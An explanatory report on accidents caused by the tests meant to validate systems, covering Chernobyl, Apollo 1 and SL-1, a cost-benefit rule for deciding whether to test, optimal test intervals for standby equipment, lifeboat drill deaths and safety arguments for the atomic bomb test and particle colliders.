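# Accidents caused by the tests meant to validate systems

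## What counts as an accident caused by a test

A test-caused accident is harm that would not have happened, or not at that time and place, without a test or the work around it. People test a system to learn whether it is safe or ready for service (its intended normal use), but occasionally the test wrecks the system or kills people working on it.

Three such accidents are far better known than the rest. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could briefly power the Unit 4 reactor's cooling pumps. During the test, the reactor's power surged out of control and destroyed it. On 27 January 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing their launch in the cabin of Apollo 1, on the launch pad, when a fire started. By the time the ground crew opened the hatches, it was too late to save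 them. On 3 January 1961, three servicemen in Idaho were reassembling the top of SL-1, a small US Army reactor, after the day shift had fitted wires into it for a later measurement. The reactor exploded and killed them.

Two of the three accidents happened in nuclear reactors, and the same few terms apply to both. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, producing a chain reaction. A control rod contains a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing it into the core damps the reaction and pulling it out lets the reaction grow. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from holding steady. If each fission leads on average to k further fissions, the reactivity is (k − 1)/k, which is negative while the reaction dies away and positive while it grows. At zero the reactor is critical, which is the ordinary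 condition of any reactor running at constant power. A small share of the neutrons, under one per cent in uranium fuel, emerges with a delay, often of several seconds. This slows the growth of power enough for people and machinery to keep up. Once the reactivity reaches that share, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. The reactor is then prompt critical, and its power can multiply faster than anyone could push a rod back in. At SL-1 the burst of heat took about four milliseconds, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*. A small movement of a control rod can take a reactor from critical to prompt critical. Combustion Engineering, the company that ran SL-1, estimated in *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961) that, with the other rods fully in, the reactor became critical with the central rod at 17.3 inches on its scale and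 prompt critical at 19.5.

### The counterfactual question

To decide whether a test caused an accident, one asks whether the harm would have occurred if the system had gone into service untested. If lightning strikes an aircraft during a taxiing trial, and the aircraft would have stood on the same apron anyway, the test did not cause the damage. If a tyre with a hidden defect bursts during the trial, the test caused the accident only in a limited sense. The tyre would have failed on some later runway, so the test determined only when and where it burst. If the brakes catch fire because the trial required ten emergency stops in a row, which no airline would ever require, the test also created the danger.

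The answer is seldom so firm in real cases, because it depends on a judgement of how likely the harm was in normal service. It helps to know whether the conditions that caused the damage also occurred in service, and whether similar failures had already happened there.

The line between testing and service is not always clear. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had been in commercial operation since March 1984, according to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The Hong Kong Observatory's *The Chernobyl accident* recounts that the reactor's operators fitted the test into a shutdown for routine maintenance. For a machine already in service, the question is whether the harm would have occurred if it had stayed in service without the test.

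### Four kinds of test-caused accident

Put to different accidents, the question separates four kinds, which call for different precautions. One accident can belong to more than one of them.

**A flaw that service would have exposed anyway.** A rocket engine with a cracked turbine blade might burst on a test stand while everyone is in a bunker. It would have burst in flight too. The owners have lost an engine, but they have learned about the blade with as little harm as possible and can reasonably call the test a success. That judgment depends on the exposure, meaning the people, equipment and outside parties that a failure during the test could harm. If a crew had been strapped in above the engine, the test would have been a disaster even though it revealed the same flaw.

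Apollo 1 largely belongs here. Its cabin held pure oxygen, in which things burn far more fiercely than in air. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* reproduces a page from a 1968 report in which a Senate committee blamed overconfidence on NASA's long run of successes in testing and launching spacecraft with pure oxygen at pressures up to 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure. The atmosphere that fed the fire was therefore used in service as well as in the rehearsal. Earlier crews had used it safely, so Apollo 1 would not necessarily have burned on launch day. The committee also noted that NASA had not closely controlled the amount and placing of combustible material in the cabin, so the cabin might have been less flammable in flight. Still, the danger was real, and NASA changed the design and its procedures after the fire revealed it, though it would have learned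 much the same from a fire in an empty cabin on the pad.

Some tests introduce a danger that would not have arisen if the system had gone into service untested. This report calls such a danger an **added hazard**. For example, engineers may pump a pressure vessel to well above its working pressure to prove its strength, or switch off an automatic safety function because it would interrupt the trial. Because planners choose an added hazard, they can write it down beforehand and decide what protection it requires.

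None of the three famous accidents is a pure example. The Chernobyl test added a hazard of this sort, because its programme required the operators to isolate the emergency core cooling system, which feeds water to the reactor if the normal supply fails. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 findings. They criticised the operators for leaving the system isolated for so long, but judged that its absence had no effect on how the accident began or developed. A test can add a serious hazard that plays no part in the harm that follows, so the presence of such a hazard is not enough to classify an accident.

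**A state nobody had analysed.** A test often puts a system into a state that ordinary use does not, and the people in charge may not know how it behaves there. They cannot list the danger in advance as they could an overpressure or a disabled alarm. This was the main problem at Chernobyl. The IAEA advisers said one of the chief causes was that the operators had brought the reactor to a state that no procedure specified and no independent safety body had investigated. The operators began the test at 200 megawatts of thermal power instead of the planned 700, with almost all the control rods withdrawn.

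Specialists had known about many of the separate hazards for years. A Soviet design institute had described several of the reactor's dangerous tendencies in a 1980 study, and engineers at another station had found a design fault in the control rods in 1983. But the people who planned and ran the test had no analysis of how these hazards would act together under its conditions. A Soviet state commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted with its own, attributed the accident to the planners' ignorance of how the reactor would behave under the conditions they were planning.

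A reactor of this type might well have been destroyed in service sooner or later without any test. The IAEA advisers listed other events, among them a failed pump and a ruptured fuel channel, that could have started an almost identical accident. They also pointed to a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same design in Leningrad, where the crew had been running with too few control rods in the core. Some specialists regard it as a forerunner of Chernobyl. The Soviet commission went further and thought that the reactor's characteristics made emergencies all but inevitable. In normal running, however, a quick rise in power tended to die down without intervention, whereas on the night of the test it caused further rises. A destructive accident therefore required an unusual state as well as the flaw, and the attempt to run the test led the operators into one. Chernobyl fits best among the accidents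 in unanalysed states, though there is a substantial case that it also exposed a flaw that service would have exposed in time.

Preparing a system for a test often involves opening it, attaching instruments or removing covers, and someone has to restore it afterwards. This work can cause harm even when no test is running. SL-1 is the standard example, but it is also the hardest to fit within the definition.

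The day shift at SL-1 had inserted 44 cobalt wires into the core so that engineers could later map its neutron distribution. According to Idaho National Laboratory's history, they had moved shielding blocks and disconnected the control rods from their drives to reach the core. The evening crew had to reconnect the rods, which included lifting each one about three inches by hand. In General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), the engineers who took the wreck apart concluded that the central rod had risen about 20 inches, and that only lifting by hand fitted the evidence.

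The wires explain why three men were handling the rods that night, so SL-1 qualifies under the words "not then and there". It is still a borderline case. The reactor was shut down and the measurement had not begun. Lifting rods by hand was not specific to the measurement either. The military crews had taken the drives apart and reassembled them many times before, Combustion Engineering reported, and would have continued to do so even if no neutron measurement had been planned. The same explosion could have followed an ordinary repair. SL-1 was also a prototype, which Combustion Engineering operated to gain experience, train crews and try out components for later designs. Its service was itself a kind of extended trial, so it makes only partial sense to ask what would have happened had it gone into service untested.

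The practical case for counting the SL-1 accident as one caused by a test is stronger than the logical one. People take fewer precautions with work they regard as separate from a test. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the government's investigating board observed that the organisation had treated the handling of rods during a shutdown as a routine job. The board thought that additional supervisors would otherwise have been present and might have prevented the accident. It was writing before General Electric had examined the core, and it offered this only as a possibility. But a definition that excluded SL-1 would encourage people to keep treating such work as routine.

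### The danger of not testing

Chernobyl is also evidence that skipping a test can be dangerous. Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without anyone having tested whether its slowing turbine could power the pumps. If the station lost its electricity supply in an accident, the emergency diesel generators would need time to start, and the energy left in the turbine was supposed to keep feedwater pumps running in the meantime, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains. The Soviet commission held that engineers should complete such a test before a reactor starts work. They had tried it on the neighbouring Unit 3 in 1982, but the generator could not supply adequate current for long enough, so Unit 4 began operating with a safety feature that had already failed a test. IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, attributes the skipped commissioning tests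 to a year-end deadline for energy production.

Delaying the test did not make it safer. In the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, the effect of steam on the chain reaction changed as the fuel aged. After the accident, specialists calculated what would happen if a core lost all its cooling water, and the IAEA advisers cited their results. Reactivity would fall in a core with fresh fuel, but in one that had settled into regular refuelling it would rise by four to five times the amount that takes a critical reactor to prompt critical. A test in 1983 would still have carried some risk, because the control rods were faulty from the beginning, but the reactor would have been more stable than the one the operators were struggling to control in April 1986.

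## Deciding whether a test is worth its risk

Postponing the Chernobyl test exchanged one risk for another, and anyone deciding whether to test a system faces the same kind of choice. A short calculation can compare the expected losses from testing with those from not testing.

### The decision rule

Suppose a system may contain a flaw. The comparison needs six quantities, with all the losses in the same unit:

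- p is the chance that the system has the flaw.
- d is the chance that the test reveals the flaw if it is there.
- L is the loss if the flaw shows itself in service.
- E is the loss if the flaw shows itself during the test.
- h is the expected harm from added hazards.
- c is the cost of the test in money, time and wear.

If the owners skip the test, their expected loss is p·L. If they run it, they pay h + c whatever happens. With probability p·d the test reveals a flaw and they lose E. With probability p·(1 − d) the test misses a flaw, which later costs them L in service. Subtracting the expected loss with the test from the expected loss without it leaves p·d·(L − E) − h − c, so testing pays when

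p·d·(L − E) > h + c.

If a system has a one in ten chance of a flaw, and a test would find that flaw four times out of five, then p = 0.1 and d = 0.8. With L = 100, E = 5, h = 2 and c = 1, the left side is 7.6 and the right side is 3, so the owners should test.

| Expected loss | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw shows in the test | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flaw shows in service | 10 | 2 |
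| Added hazards and cost | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5.4 |

Planners rarely know these quantities well, but they can ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to reverse the decision. With the other values unchanged, the test is no longer worth its risk if E exceeds 62.5, h exceeds 6.6, p falls below about 0.04 or d falls below about 0.32. A planner who is sure only that E lies between 2 and 20 therefore doesn't need a better estimate of E.

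The rule assumes that an undiscovered flaw will certainly cause its loss in service, and that the owners will act on what they learn. If a deadline forces the system into service whatever the result, even an excellent test prevents no loss. False alarms also cost money, which should be included in c. A system that passes may still have a flaw, and the chance of this is p·(1 − d)/(1 − p·d), or about 2 per cent in the example.

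Making a test more realistic can make it less worthwhile. Real crews, real fuel and full power tend to raise d, because more flaws show up, but they also raise E. Suppose putting people aboard in the example raised d from 0.8 to 0.95 and E from 5 to 40. The left side of the rule would fall from 7.6 to 5.7. Moving people away or testing a smaller version has the opposite effect. Planners can also easily underestimate the harm a test can do, as NASA did before the Apollo 1 fire.

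### Plans used once and plans used many times

When E equals L, the left side of the rule is zero. The test then incurs h + c and saves nothing, no matter how likely the flaw is or how reliably the test would reveal it. This is usually the case with a live trial, which means carrying out the real action on the real system to see whether it works. Suppose a demolition crew wants to know whether felling a chimney will damage the house beside it. Felling the chimney would answer the question, but too late to prevent any damage. The crew needs a test with a smaller E, such as a calculation or felling a similar chimney in an empty field.

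A live trial can still be worth its risk if people will use the plan many times. Suppose a water company intends to change the treatment at 50 plants on the same day. If the new treatment has a flaw that causes a loss of 100 at each plant, the company would lose 5,000. If it tries one plant first, it would lose 100 there and could spare the other 49. For n simultaneous uses, the left side of the rule becomes p·d·(n·L − E). With p and d as before and E equal to L, this is 0.08 × 4,900, or 392, while h + c is perhaps 3.

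A trial reduces the total harm only if the harm would be repeated without it. If the company already planned to change one plant at a time, and would notice the damage at the first, the first ordinary use serves as the trial and a separate one adds nothing. A trial is worth more where damage is slow or hard to see, because the flaw could otherwise spread to every plant before anyone noticed. However, the trial must last long enough for the damage to appear.

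Flaws that appear only occasionally are harder to test for. If a flaw does harm in one use out of a hundred, a single trial has a d of only 0.01. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw requires about 300 trials, each of which adds its own h and c.

### How often to test standby equipment

A backup generator or a fire pump can fail while it stands idle, and nobody notices until someone tests it or needs it in an emergency. Its owners therefore have to decide how often to test it. Frequent tests find failures early, but equipment often cannot respond to a real emergency while it is being tested.

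Suppose the equipment fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the operators test it every T hours, and each test puts it out of action for τ hours. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. A failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so on average it lies undiscovered for T/2 hours. The equipment therefore spends a fraction λT/2 of the time broken and a fraction of about τ/T under test. Its average unavailability, the share of time in which it could not respond, is about

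λT/2 + τ/T.

Longer intervals between tests increase the unavailability from undiscovered failures, λT/2, and reduce the unavailability from the tests, τ/T. The sum is lowest where its slope, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, which gives T = √(2τ/λ). With a failure rate λ of 0.00001 per hour and a test downtime τ of 2 hours, the best interval is 632 hours, or about 26 days. The equipment is then unavailable 0.63 per cent of the time, half from each cause.

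Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, derived this result for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and tabulated it for a wide range of failure rates and test times. Their tables show that operators need not test at exactly the best interval. For equipment with a best interval of 447 hours, any interval from 287 to 697 hours raises unavailability by no more than 10 per cent. In the example above, the equivalent range is about 17 to 41 days.

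For the same reason, uncertainty about the failure rate matters less than one might expect. Lofgren and colleagues considered a component with a four-hour test and a failure rate of about three per million hours, for which the formula gives an interval of 1,633 hours. If the true rate could be roughly three times higher or lower, the best interval could be anywhere from 894 to 2,828 hours, which still rules out testing only once a year. But if the operators kept to 1,633 hours and the true rate was at the high end, the component's unavailability would be less than 20 per cent above its minimum.

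The formula leaves out any harm the tests do. If each test has the same small chance of leaving the equipment broken until the next test, the share of time lost is the same at any interval, so this harm doesn't change the best interval. But a test can also start an accident, and testing more often then means more accidents.

To include these accidents, let a be the chance that one test starts an accident as bad as the one the equipment exists to prevent, and let D be the average time in hours between real emergencies. Accidents from tests occur at a rate of a/T. Accidents from missing equipment occur at a rate equal to the unavailability divided by D. Adding the two and minimising as before gives

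T = √(2(τ + aD)/λ).

Accidents started by tests thus have the same effect as aD extra hours of downtime per test. If a real emergency comes once in ten years, or every 87,600 hours, and one test in 10,000 starts an accident, aD is nearly 9 hours. Even this small chance of starting an accident matters far more than the two hours of protection lost during each test, and it raises the best interval in the earlier example from 26 days to 61.

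In *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a 1992 study for the NRC, Kim, Martorell and colleagues used records from working reactors to compare the risk a test detects with the risk it causes. The detected risk comes from failures that occur between tests. A test can cause risk by upsetting the plant, wearing out equipment, leaving it wrongly set or taking it out of action. Kim and colleagues called a test "risk-effective" if it detected more risk than it caused. They measured both as contributions to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, using an existing risk model of Unit 2 at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania.

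Their most complete example is the test of the main steam isolation valves in boiling water reactors. These valves shut the pipes that carry steam from the reactor to the turbine, so radioactive coolant cannot escape from the containment building. Operators usually tested them every three months while the reactor was running. A valve that closes by mistake can force the reactor to shut down and obstruct the normal way of removing its heat. The reactor then depends on other safety systems, which have a small chance of failing.

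Kim and colleagues examined the 1985 records of 30 boiling water reactors and found nine upsets of the relevant type, three of them during isolation valve tests. They therefore attributed to the tests a third of the core damage risk from such upsets, or 1.81 × 10⁻⁷ a year (about one chance in 5.5 million). The risk the tests detected was 5.18 × 10⁻⁷ a year, nearly three times as much. Shorter intervals between tests would reduce the risk detected and increase the risk caused, and the two would be equal at an interval of 54 days.

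Some stations were testing more often than that. At Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, operators were running a fortnightly test in February 1985 when a faulty switch let a valve close completely instead of stopping a tenth of the way. Kim and colleagues concluded that, if their assumptions held for such a station, fortnightly tests would do more harm than good. In their model, the tests would cause about 15 times as much risk as they detected.

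The 54-day figure is rough. It rests on three events, and Kim and colleagues assumed that all 30 reactors tested quarterly, though they knew that some did not. They also used a general frequency of upsets from the Peach Bottom model, which put the chance of an upset at about one in 15 tests. Three upsets in 30 reactor-years of quarterly testing would be one in 40 tests. With that lower rate, the break-even interval would be about 33 days, which still counts against fortnightly testing.

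A test can also be risk-effective when it is done far too rarely. As the interval grows, more failures build up between tests, so each test detects more risk even as the equipment becomes less reliable. The comparison helps find the shortest sensible interval, but total risk is the better guide to the longest. Kim and colleagues calculated that extending the valve interval from 91 days to 150 would raise total risk from 6.99 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.64 × 10⁻⁷ a year. They considered this 38 per cent increase marginal, and in absolute terms it is. The NRC used a similar analysis to put the best interval at about two months, with little added risk from going slightly beyond it. It found this consistent with the three months that engineers had recommended on judgement alone.

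Each test start strains an emergency diesel generator, and the damage accumulates until the next overhaul. In Kim and colleagues' model, monthly tests began to cause more risk than they detected after 61 tests, about five years after an overhaul. With quarterly testing, this happened after 111 tests, or about 28 years, but the total risk by then was about three times as high as when monthly testing reached the same point.

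The method also depends on what the records and risk models contain. Tests of the turbine's overspeed protection had caused six upsets in 1985, but the Peach Bottom model did not include the valves involved, so Kim and colleagues could not say how much risk those tests detected. They found no upsets from two other tests in that year's records, and warned that one year of data was too little for a meaningful result. Later guidance from NEI (2007), the US nuclear industry's trade association, calls for periodic reassessment when a plant changes its test intervals.

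### Lifeboat drills

The figures for lifeboat drills are counts of actual deaths and injuries, whereas the reactor figures are estimates of accidents that have not happened. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch covered ten years of cases from its database in *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001). Lifeboats and their launching gear killed 12 professional seafarers and injured 87 in that period, all during exercises or testing. The branch received no report in those years of anyone using a lifeboat to escape from a ship.

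Other accidents on merchant ships killed 73 seafarers in those years, so lifeboat accidents caused 12 of the 85 deaths, or 14 per cent. (MAIB gives 16 per cent, apparently because it divided by 73.) Lifeboat accidents killed as many people as entering confined spaces or falling overboard.

Seven of the 12 died in accidents with the hooks that hold up a lifeboat, six of them in one accident. International rules required ships built after 1 July 1986 to have hooks that the crew could open while the boat's weight was still on them. In many designs a cam holds each hook shut. If the crew do not turn the cam fully back when they recover the boat after a drill, the hook may open by itself at any time before the boat is next in the water, including at the start of the next drill. One end of the boat may then drop, or the whole boat may fall with people inside.

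Two more men died when an experimental arrangement of tackle overloaded the davits, the arms that swing a lifeboat out and lower it. MAIB advised people to expect failures during davit tests and to plan the work so that a failure puts nobody at risk.

Most of the nine lifeboat accidents between 1991 and 1998 that Australia reported to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that sets shipping safety rules, happened during training or exercises. According to Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer, a joint study by three industry bodies in 2000 also found that most lifeboat accidents happened in routine drills and maintenance. Most of the people killed or injured were inside the boat.

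Twelve days after MAIB published its review, a crew member of the container ship *Nicolai Maersk* died in a drill in Auckland. *Container vessel Nicolai Maersk, fatality during lifeboat drill*, a report by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), describes how the crew were trying to stow a lifeboat, but the winch motor kept cutting out on overload. They closed an electrical contactor by hand to keep the motor running, which bypassed the switches meant to stop it. The winch pulled the davit arms hard against their stops, and both wires holding the boat broke.

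Lifeboat drills could still be worth their risk, even though ten years of British records show twelve deaths and no rescues. The disasters they prepare for can involve hundreds of people but are rare enough that a decade of records could easily contain none. In May 1999, everyone aboard the cruise ship *Sun Vista*, registered in the Bahamas, escaped by lifeboat in the Malacca Strait. At 1.2 deaths a year, drills would save as many lives as they take if they saved 120 people once a century, but nobody knows whether they do. Crews usually practise in good weather, so they learn little about launching in a storm. MAIB also worried that frightened crews would avoid drills and lose the skills they needed.

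The rule suggests looking for a drill that keeps most of the benefit and does less harm. MAIB noted that the danger lay mainly in lowering and recovering boats with people inside. It said that launching them empty would remove this danger, though an empty boat might be hard to control. It recommended that the IMO study whether ships still needed lifeboats at all. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency later hired the consultants Burness Corlett - Three Quays (2006) to propose safer designs. The IMO kept lifeboats but changed the drills. From 2006 its rules no longer required the crew to be aboard while a boat was lowered in a drill. In 2011 it ordered shipowners to modify or replace older release hooks that did not meet stricter standards.

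### Losses that nobody could recover from

Some failures would be so bad that no test could be worth running if it risked causing one. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the American project considered whether the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb to find out would have been a live trial with E equal to L, so the physicists had to rely on calculation.

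Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy fusion could release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. Nobody had measured the fusion rates they needed, so they assumed high ones to be safe. They found that the losses would still exceed the gains, and concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely. But they thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

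A calculation is itself a kind of test, with an E close to zero. Its weakness is that it may miss the flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks of very great harm, this weakness can matter more than the answer. If experts calculate a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, they have found the chance of catastrophe provided that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

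P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, as the experts estimate, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

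One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Retractions are only a rough guide to error rates, since some are for misconduct and many errors never lead to a retraction. The rate in physics may also be different.

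Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old contained an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produced heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

Their example of a bad model is itself an accident caused by a test. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, American designers expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were highly qualified and knew the stakes were high,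 but their estimate of E was still badly wrong.

Ord and colleagues applied the argument to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a dangerous form of matter. One analysis, a key part of the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State, put the risk from such matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. It reached that figure in about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

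The Brookhaven safety case had a flaw that no one noticed until the collider had run for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or other visible bodies. But people could observe this only if the Earth had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it appeared. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion that the risk was tiny still held.

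That outcome bears on the weakest part of the case against colliders, which is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, P(X | not A). A flaw does not make a catastrophe likely. The result depends heavily on this probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good value for it. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and that the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. A physicist could answer that 0.15 per cent is already very high for a disaster that no established theory predicts. Their formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that the dispute is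 over P(X | not A) and not the published risk.

Ord and colleagues answered several objections that they raised to their own argument. One is that doubt about an argument seems as likely to lower a risk as to raise it. They replied that when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They replied that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody has proposed a way in which one could destroy the world, but it works less well where someone has proposed a mechanism, as with colliders and the atmosphere.

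Their own argument might also be wrong. They calculated that even if the chance of this were 90 per cent, the risk in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

Courts have to judge such figures without being able to check the physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) supports the argument of Ord and colleagues and contrasts it with remarks by Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had helped write a safety analysis for the Geneva collider and who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an estimate of the overall risk, even if all its steps are correct.

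A second argument that does not depend on the first makes a safety case more reliable, while more decimal places in the same calculation do not. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Mangano combined several arguments in their 2008 analysis of black holes. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural collisions would then already have produced dangerous ones. If both of those arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any one argument. They recommended that other people repeat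 the calculations independently, and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

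## Judging how dangerous the test itself is: the Apollo 1 fire

The rule for deciding whether to test requires an estimate of the harm the test could do. Organisations often reduce this estimate to a formal yes-or-no decision about whether the test is hazardous. This **hazard classification** determines which precautions people take and whose approval they need. NASA did not classify the Apollo 1 rehearsal as hazardous, so nobody had planned how to get the three crew members out if the cabin caught fire.

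### The plugs-out test

Engineers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida called the rehearsal the plugs-out test. Near the end of a simulated countdown, with no fuel in the rocket, they would disconnect the cables and hoses that joined the spacecraft to the ground, leaving it to run as it would in flight. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which uses the mission's official number, lists three aims: to confirm that the spacecraft and rocket worked together without ground equipment, to confirm that unplugging them caused no electrical interference, and then to have the astronauts practise an emergency escape without help.

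Gus Grissom, the commander, climbed into the left-hand couch at about 1 p.m. on 27 January 1967. Edward White took the centre couch and Roger Chaffee the right. Grissom noticed an odour in the oxygen supply to the suits, and the countdown stopped for more than an hour while technicians took a sample. (Later analysis found no connection between the odour and the fire.) At about 2:45 p.m. the technicians closed the hatches and began replacing the air in the cabin with pure oxygen.

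Radio trouble then took up much of the afternoon. Grissom's microphone was stuck on, and the ground stations had difficulty talking to the crew and to one another. At 6:20 p.m. controllers stopped the countdown at T-10, ten minutes before the simulated lift-off, to fix the problem. They were still working on it when the fire began. The times below are local, and those after the loss of signal are less exact.

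| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20 | Controllers hold the countdown at T-10 minutes |
| 6:30:55 | Instruments record a brief disturbance in the spacecraft's power supply |
| 6:31:05 | An astronaut reports a fire |
| 6:31:12 | The fire becomes intense |
| 6:31:17 | A second, garbled message begins |
| 6:31:19 | The cabin bursts |
| 6:31:22 | All voice and data signals stop |
| 6:31:30 | The air in the cabin is lethal |
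| 6:32 | Rescuers start work on the hatches |
| 6:36 | All three hatches are open |
| Just before 6:40 | Firefighters reach the cabin |
| About 6:45 | Doctors arrive |

The fire probably started low down on Grissom's left. It followed nylon nets meant to keep small objects from falling into the equipment, then spread across the ceiling and scattered burning nylon. The heat raised the pressure until the cabin split open on the far side, and the escaping gas drove flames across the whole compartment. Within about six seconds most of the oxygen was gone. The dying fire then produced thick smoke and large amounts of carbon monoxide. All three men died of asphyxia, and burns contributed to their deaths.

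The innermost hatch opened inwards, so any extra pressure in the cabin held it shut. Before the fire, the pressure inside was about 2 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside. On a hatch of 1,000 square inches, for example, that is a force of 2,000 pounds. By the time the cabin burst, the difference was at least 14 psi, or 14,000 pounds on the same hatch.

The emergency procedure began with opening a valve to release the cabin pressure. Flames probably kept Grissom from reaching it, but the valve was so small that NASA estimated opening it would have delayed the cabin's bursting by less than a second. White's task was to remove the hatch while still strapped into his couch, and investigators found his buckle fastened. The Review Board concluded in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that the crew had never been able to escape. The pressure trapped them until the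 cabin burst, and they lost consciousness soon afterwards.

The workers outside fled when the cabin burst, fearing an explosion, then returned with fire extinguishers. They had to remove two outer hatches before they could reach the inner one. Some could not get their gas masks to work, and the working masks were designed for toxic fumes and were inadequate in dense smoke. Five men took turns at the hatches, working by touch and leaving to breathe. They had all three hatches open about five minutes after the first report of fire, too late to revive the crew.

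The Board never conclusively identified the source of ignition. It thought the most probable cause was an electric arc, perhaps where a power cable passed beneath a small metal door near the equipment that controlled the cabin's atmosphere. The door could have worn through the cable's insulation, but the fire destroyed both the cable and the edge of the door. Elsewhere in the cabin, investigators found many examples of badly installed wiring.

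Live wiring ran through every part of a cabin full of oxygen and flammable material, and the men inside could not leave quickly. Those facts were enough for someone to classify the test as dangerous beforehand, without knowing which wire would fail.

### How the test escaped the hazardous label

NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous only if it involved fuelled vehicles, propellants that ignite on contact with each other, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live pyrotechnics or an altitude chamber. The plugs-out test used an unfuelled rocket on an ordinary launch pad, so it did not seem to involve any of these.

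A few weeks earlier, the same spacecraft had held pure oxygen at similar pressures in an altitude chamber, a sealed room from which engineers pump the air to imitate conditions in space. Under the list, chamber tests counted as hazardous but the launch pad test did not, even though the fire hazard was still present on the pad.

The safety office at Kennedy Space Center could have corrected this, but nobody sent it the procedure. Its chief explained why in a memo of 13 February 1967. An earlier review had classed the plugs-out test of spacecraft 009 as non-hazardous. After that, the contractor did not have to resubmit the same type of test unless a change made it hazardous. The classification therefore came from a test of a spacecraft that would fly without a crew, although Apollo 1, spacecraft 012, was the first Apollo spacecraft intended to carry people.

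This rule for resubmitting tests was circular. Deciding whether a change had made a test hazardous required reassessing its dangers, but the specialists in that work would see the procedure only if someone else had already decided that it was hazardous.

The test plan had changed in ways that called for reassessment. According to the panel that examined the test procedures, in an appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, the first outline of the test dates from July 1966. On 31 October, engineers decided to run it with the flight crew aboard, the hatch closed and pure oxygen in the cabin. They had agreed to leave out a piece of test equipment that would have obstructed the hatch, which let them follow the launch-day routine throughout. The panel called the decision "a significant change in test philosophy". It came almost three months before the test, so the engineers had plenty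 of time to update the procedure and would have had time to review its classification too.

The escape practice was another addition, which the astronauts requested in September. They wanted to do it in the plugs-out test because a later rehearsal would use a fully fuelled rocket, and NASA had identified that rehearsal as hazardous. The request was reasonable, but it relied on NASA having judged the hazards of each test correctly. Because the plugs-out test looked safer, it had no emergency teams standing by.

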